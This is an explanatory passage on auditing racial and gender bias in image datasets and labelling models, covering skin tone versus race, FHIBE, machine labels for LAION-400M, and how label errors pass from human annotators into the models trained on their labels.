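Black sellers reach the first page 10 percentage points less often than other sellers. If the auditor compares sellers by skin tone, she finds a gap of only 6 points, even if every rating is correct, because 23% of darker-skinned sellers and 29% of lighter-skinned sellers reach the first page. Her result also wrongly suggests that South Asian sellers are at a disadvantage. If the search engine instead ranked East Asian sellers lower than White sellers, she might find no gap, because many people in both groups have light skin.

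Clients can also react to a name, a hairstyle or a headscarf, which a skin-tone rating does not record. But an audit that records only race would miss discrimination by skin tone, so measuring both makes sense if the budget allows.

FHIBE offers some evidence for that. Xiang and colleagues found much larger differences in software performance between groups defined by both skin tone and ancestry than between groups defined by either alone. Chance could explain part of this, because combining two characteristics produces more and smaller groups, and the largest gap among many small groups tends to be large.

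Differences in software performance by skin tone can also have causes other than skin. Person-detection software did better on lighter-skinned people in FACET but better on darker-skinned people in FHIBE. For one detection program, Xiang and colleagues found no significant difference by skin tone when they compared only images showing most of the body. The apparent effect of skin tone probably came from how people were posed or partly hidden.

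### Machine labels for LAION-400M

Programs are the only practical way to label very large collections. LAION-400M contains about 400 million captioned images from the web, and developers have used it to train image generators and other models. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used programs to label the perceived gender and race of almost 200 million people in it. Crowd workers would have cost about $14 million, at 1.2 cents an answer and three workers per label.

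A detection program drew boxes around 277 million people. Girrbach and colleagues discarded the 28% of boxes that had a side shorter than 30 pixels, because machine gender labels no longer reliably matched human ones at that size.

To label gender, the researchers gave three million of the boxes to three multimodal models, which can answer questions about pictures. Each model labelled each box "female", "male", "mixed" (for people of different genders) or "unclear". The researchers selected 100,000 boxes, nearly all of which had the same label from all three models, and used most of them to train a smaller, faster program that labelled the whole collection.

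For race, Girrbach and colleagues also searched the captions for countries and other terms associated with seven racial categories, and gave the models a million images for each category. They kept only people whom all three models put in the category the caption suggested, and added some whom all three labeled "unclear".

On boxes held back from training, the program matched the models' labels 97.2% of the time for gender and 87.4% for race. These figures measure agreement with other programs, mostly on people who were easy for those programs to classify. The selection had removed anyone whose appearance didn't fit the caption, such as a Mexican woman whom one of the models labeled White, so the program was trained mainly on people who look typical of their category.

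Girrbach and colleagues also had two people label 648 of the images. For race, the program's labels matched the annotators' almost as well as the annotators' labels matched each other (average kappa 0.638, compared with 0.654). The annotators often disagreed about who was White, Latino or Middle Eastern, and about who was East or Southeast Asian, and the program's labels often differed from theirs on the same distinctions. The program never confused women with men, but it sometimes relied on clothing to label people whose gender the annotators considered unclear.

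### What a model inherits from human labels

The two kappas are good evidence that the program can replace a human annotator, but they don't measure how often the program or the annotator matches self-identification. Suppose crowd workers' consensus matches the self-identification of 81% of Latino sellers, as it did for Feliciano's daters, and a model gives the same label as the workers for 95% of those sellers. The model could be right about 76% to 86% of them. Comparing the model with more human labels wouldn't narrow that range, because either the model or the workers could be wrong in the 5% of cases where they differ.

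A model that imitates human judgments of photographs also estimates how people appear to others. That suits the LAION-400M audit fairly well, since Girrbach and colleagues wanted to know how the images portray people of different apparent races. They found that men, and people who look Black or Middle Eastern, appeared with crime-related content more often than expected.

But the labelling models were themselves trained on large numbers of images and captions. If they associate crime with Black men, they may be more likely to label a man of ambiguous race as Black when he is in handcuffs, and the audit would find a stronger association than the images contain. The check on 648 images was too small to rule this out, because few of them would have shown anything related to crime. An auditor could test for this bias by having people label only the faces, cropped from crime-related and ordinary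 images.

Training on accurate labels can keep a program from inheriting some human errors. The best age-estimation programs, for instance, are more accurate than people when checked against birth dates. No comparable record exists for race, so developers would need a large set of self-reports. Sony and Meta did not collect theirs for training, and Sony prohibits developers from training ordinary AI models on FHIBE.

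Xiang and colleagues compared the output of two older models with people's own pronouns. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, assigned a gender-neutral description to 69% of people who use "he" but only 38% of those who use "she". It also often misgendered people whose hair didn't fit the stereotype, such as men with long hair. BLIP-2, from 2023, got pronouns wrong five times as often for people who use "she" as for people who use "he".

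These error rates shouldn't be applied to newer models, which are much more capable. The comparison is still a useful method because it reveals mistakes that human annotators might share. Before an auditor replaces her workers with a 2026 model, she should run it on photos of the sellers who answered her survey and compare its errors with the workers' for each group.

The auditor may already be paying for machine labels without knowing it. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West estimated in 2023 that between 33% and 46% of the Mechanical Turk workers they hired to summarise research abstracts had used a language model. Choosing a race from a list takes much less effort, so workers have less reason to use a model for it. But if three workers do send a photograph to the same model, the auditor counts one judgment three times, which raises her kappa. Near-perfect agreement on faces that people normally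 disagree about, such as those of multiracial sellers, would be a warning sign.
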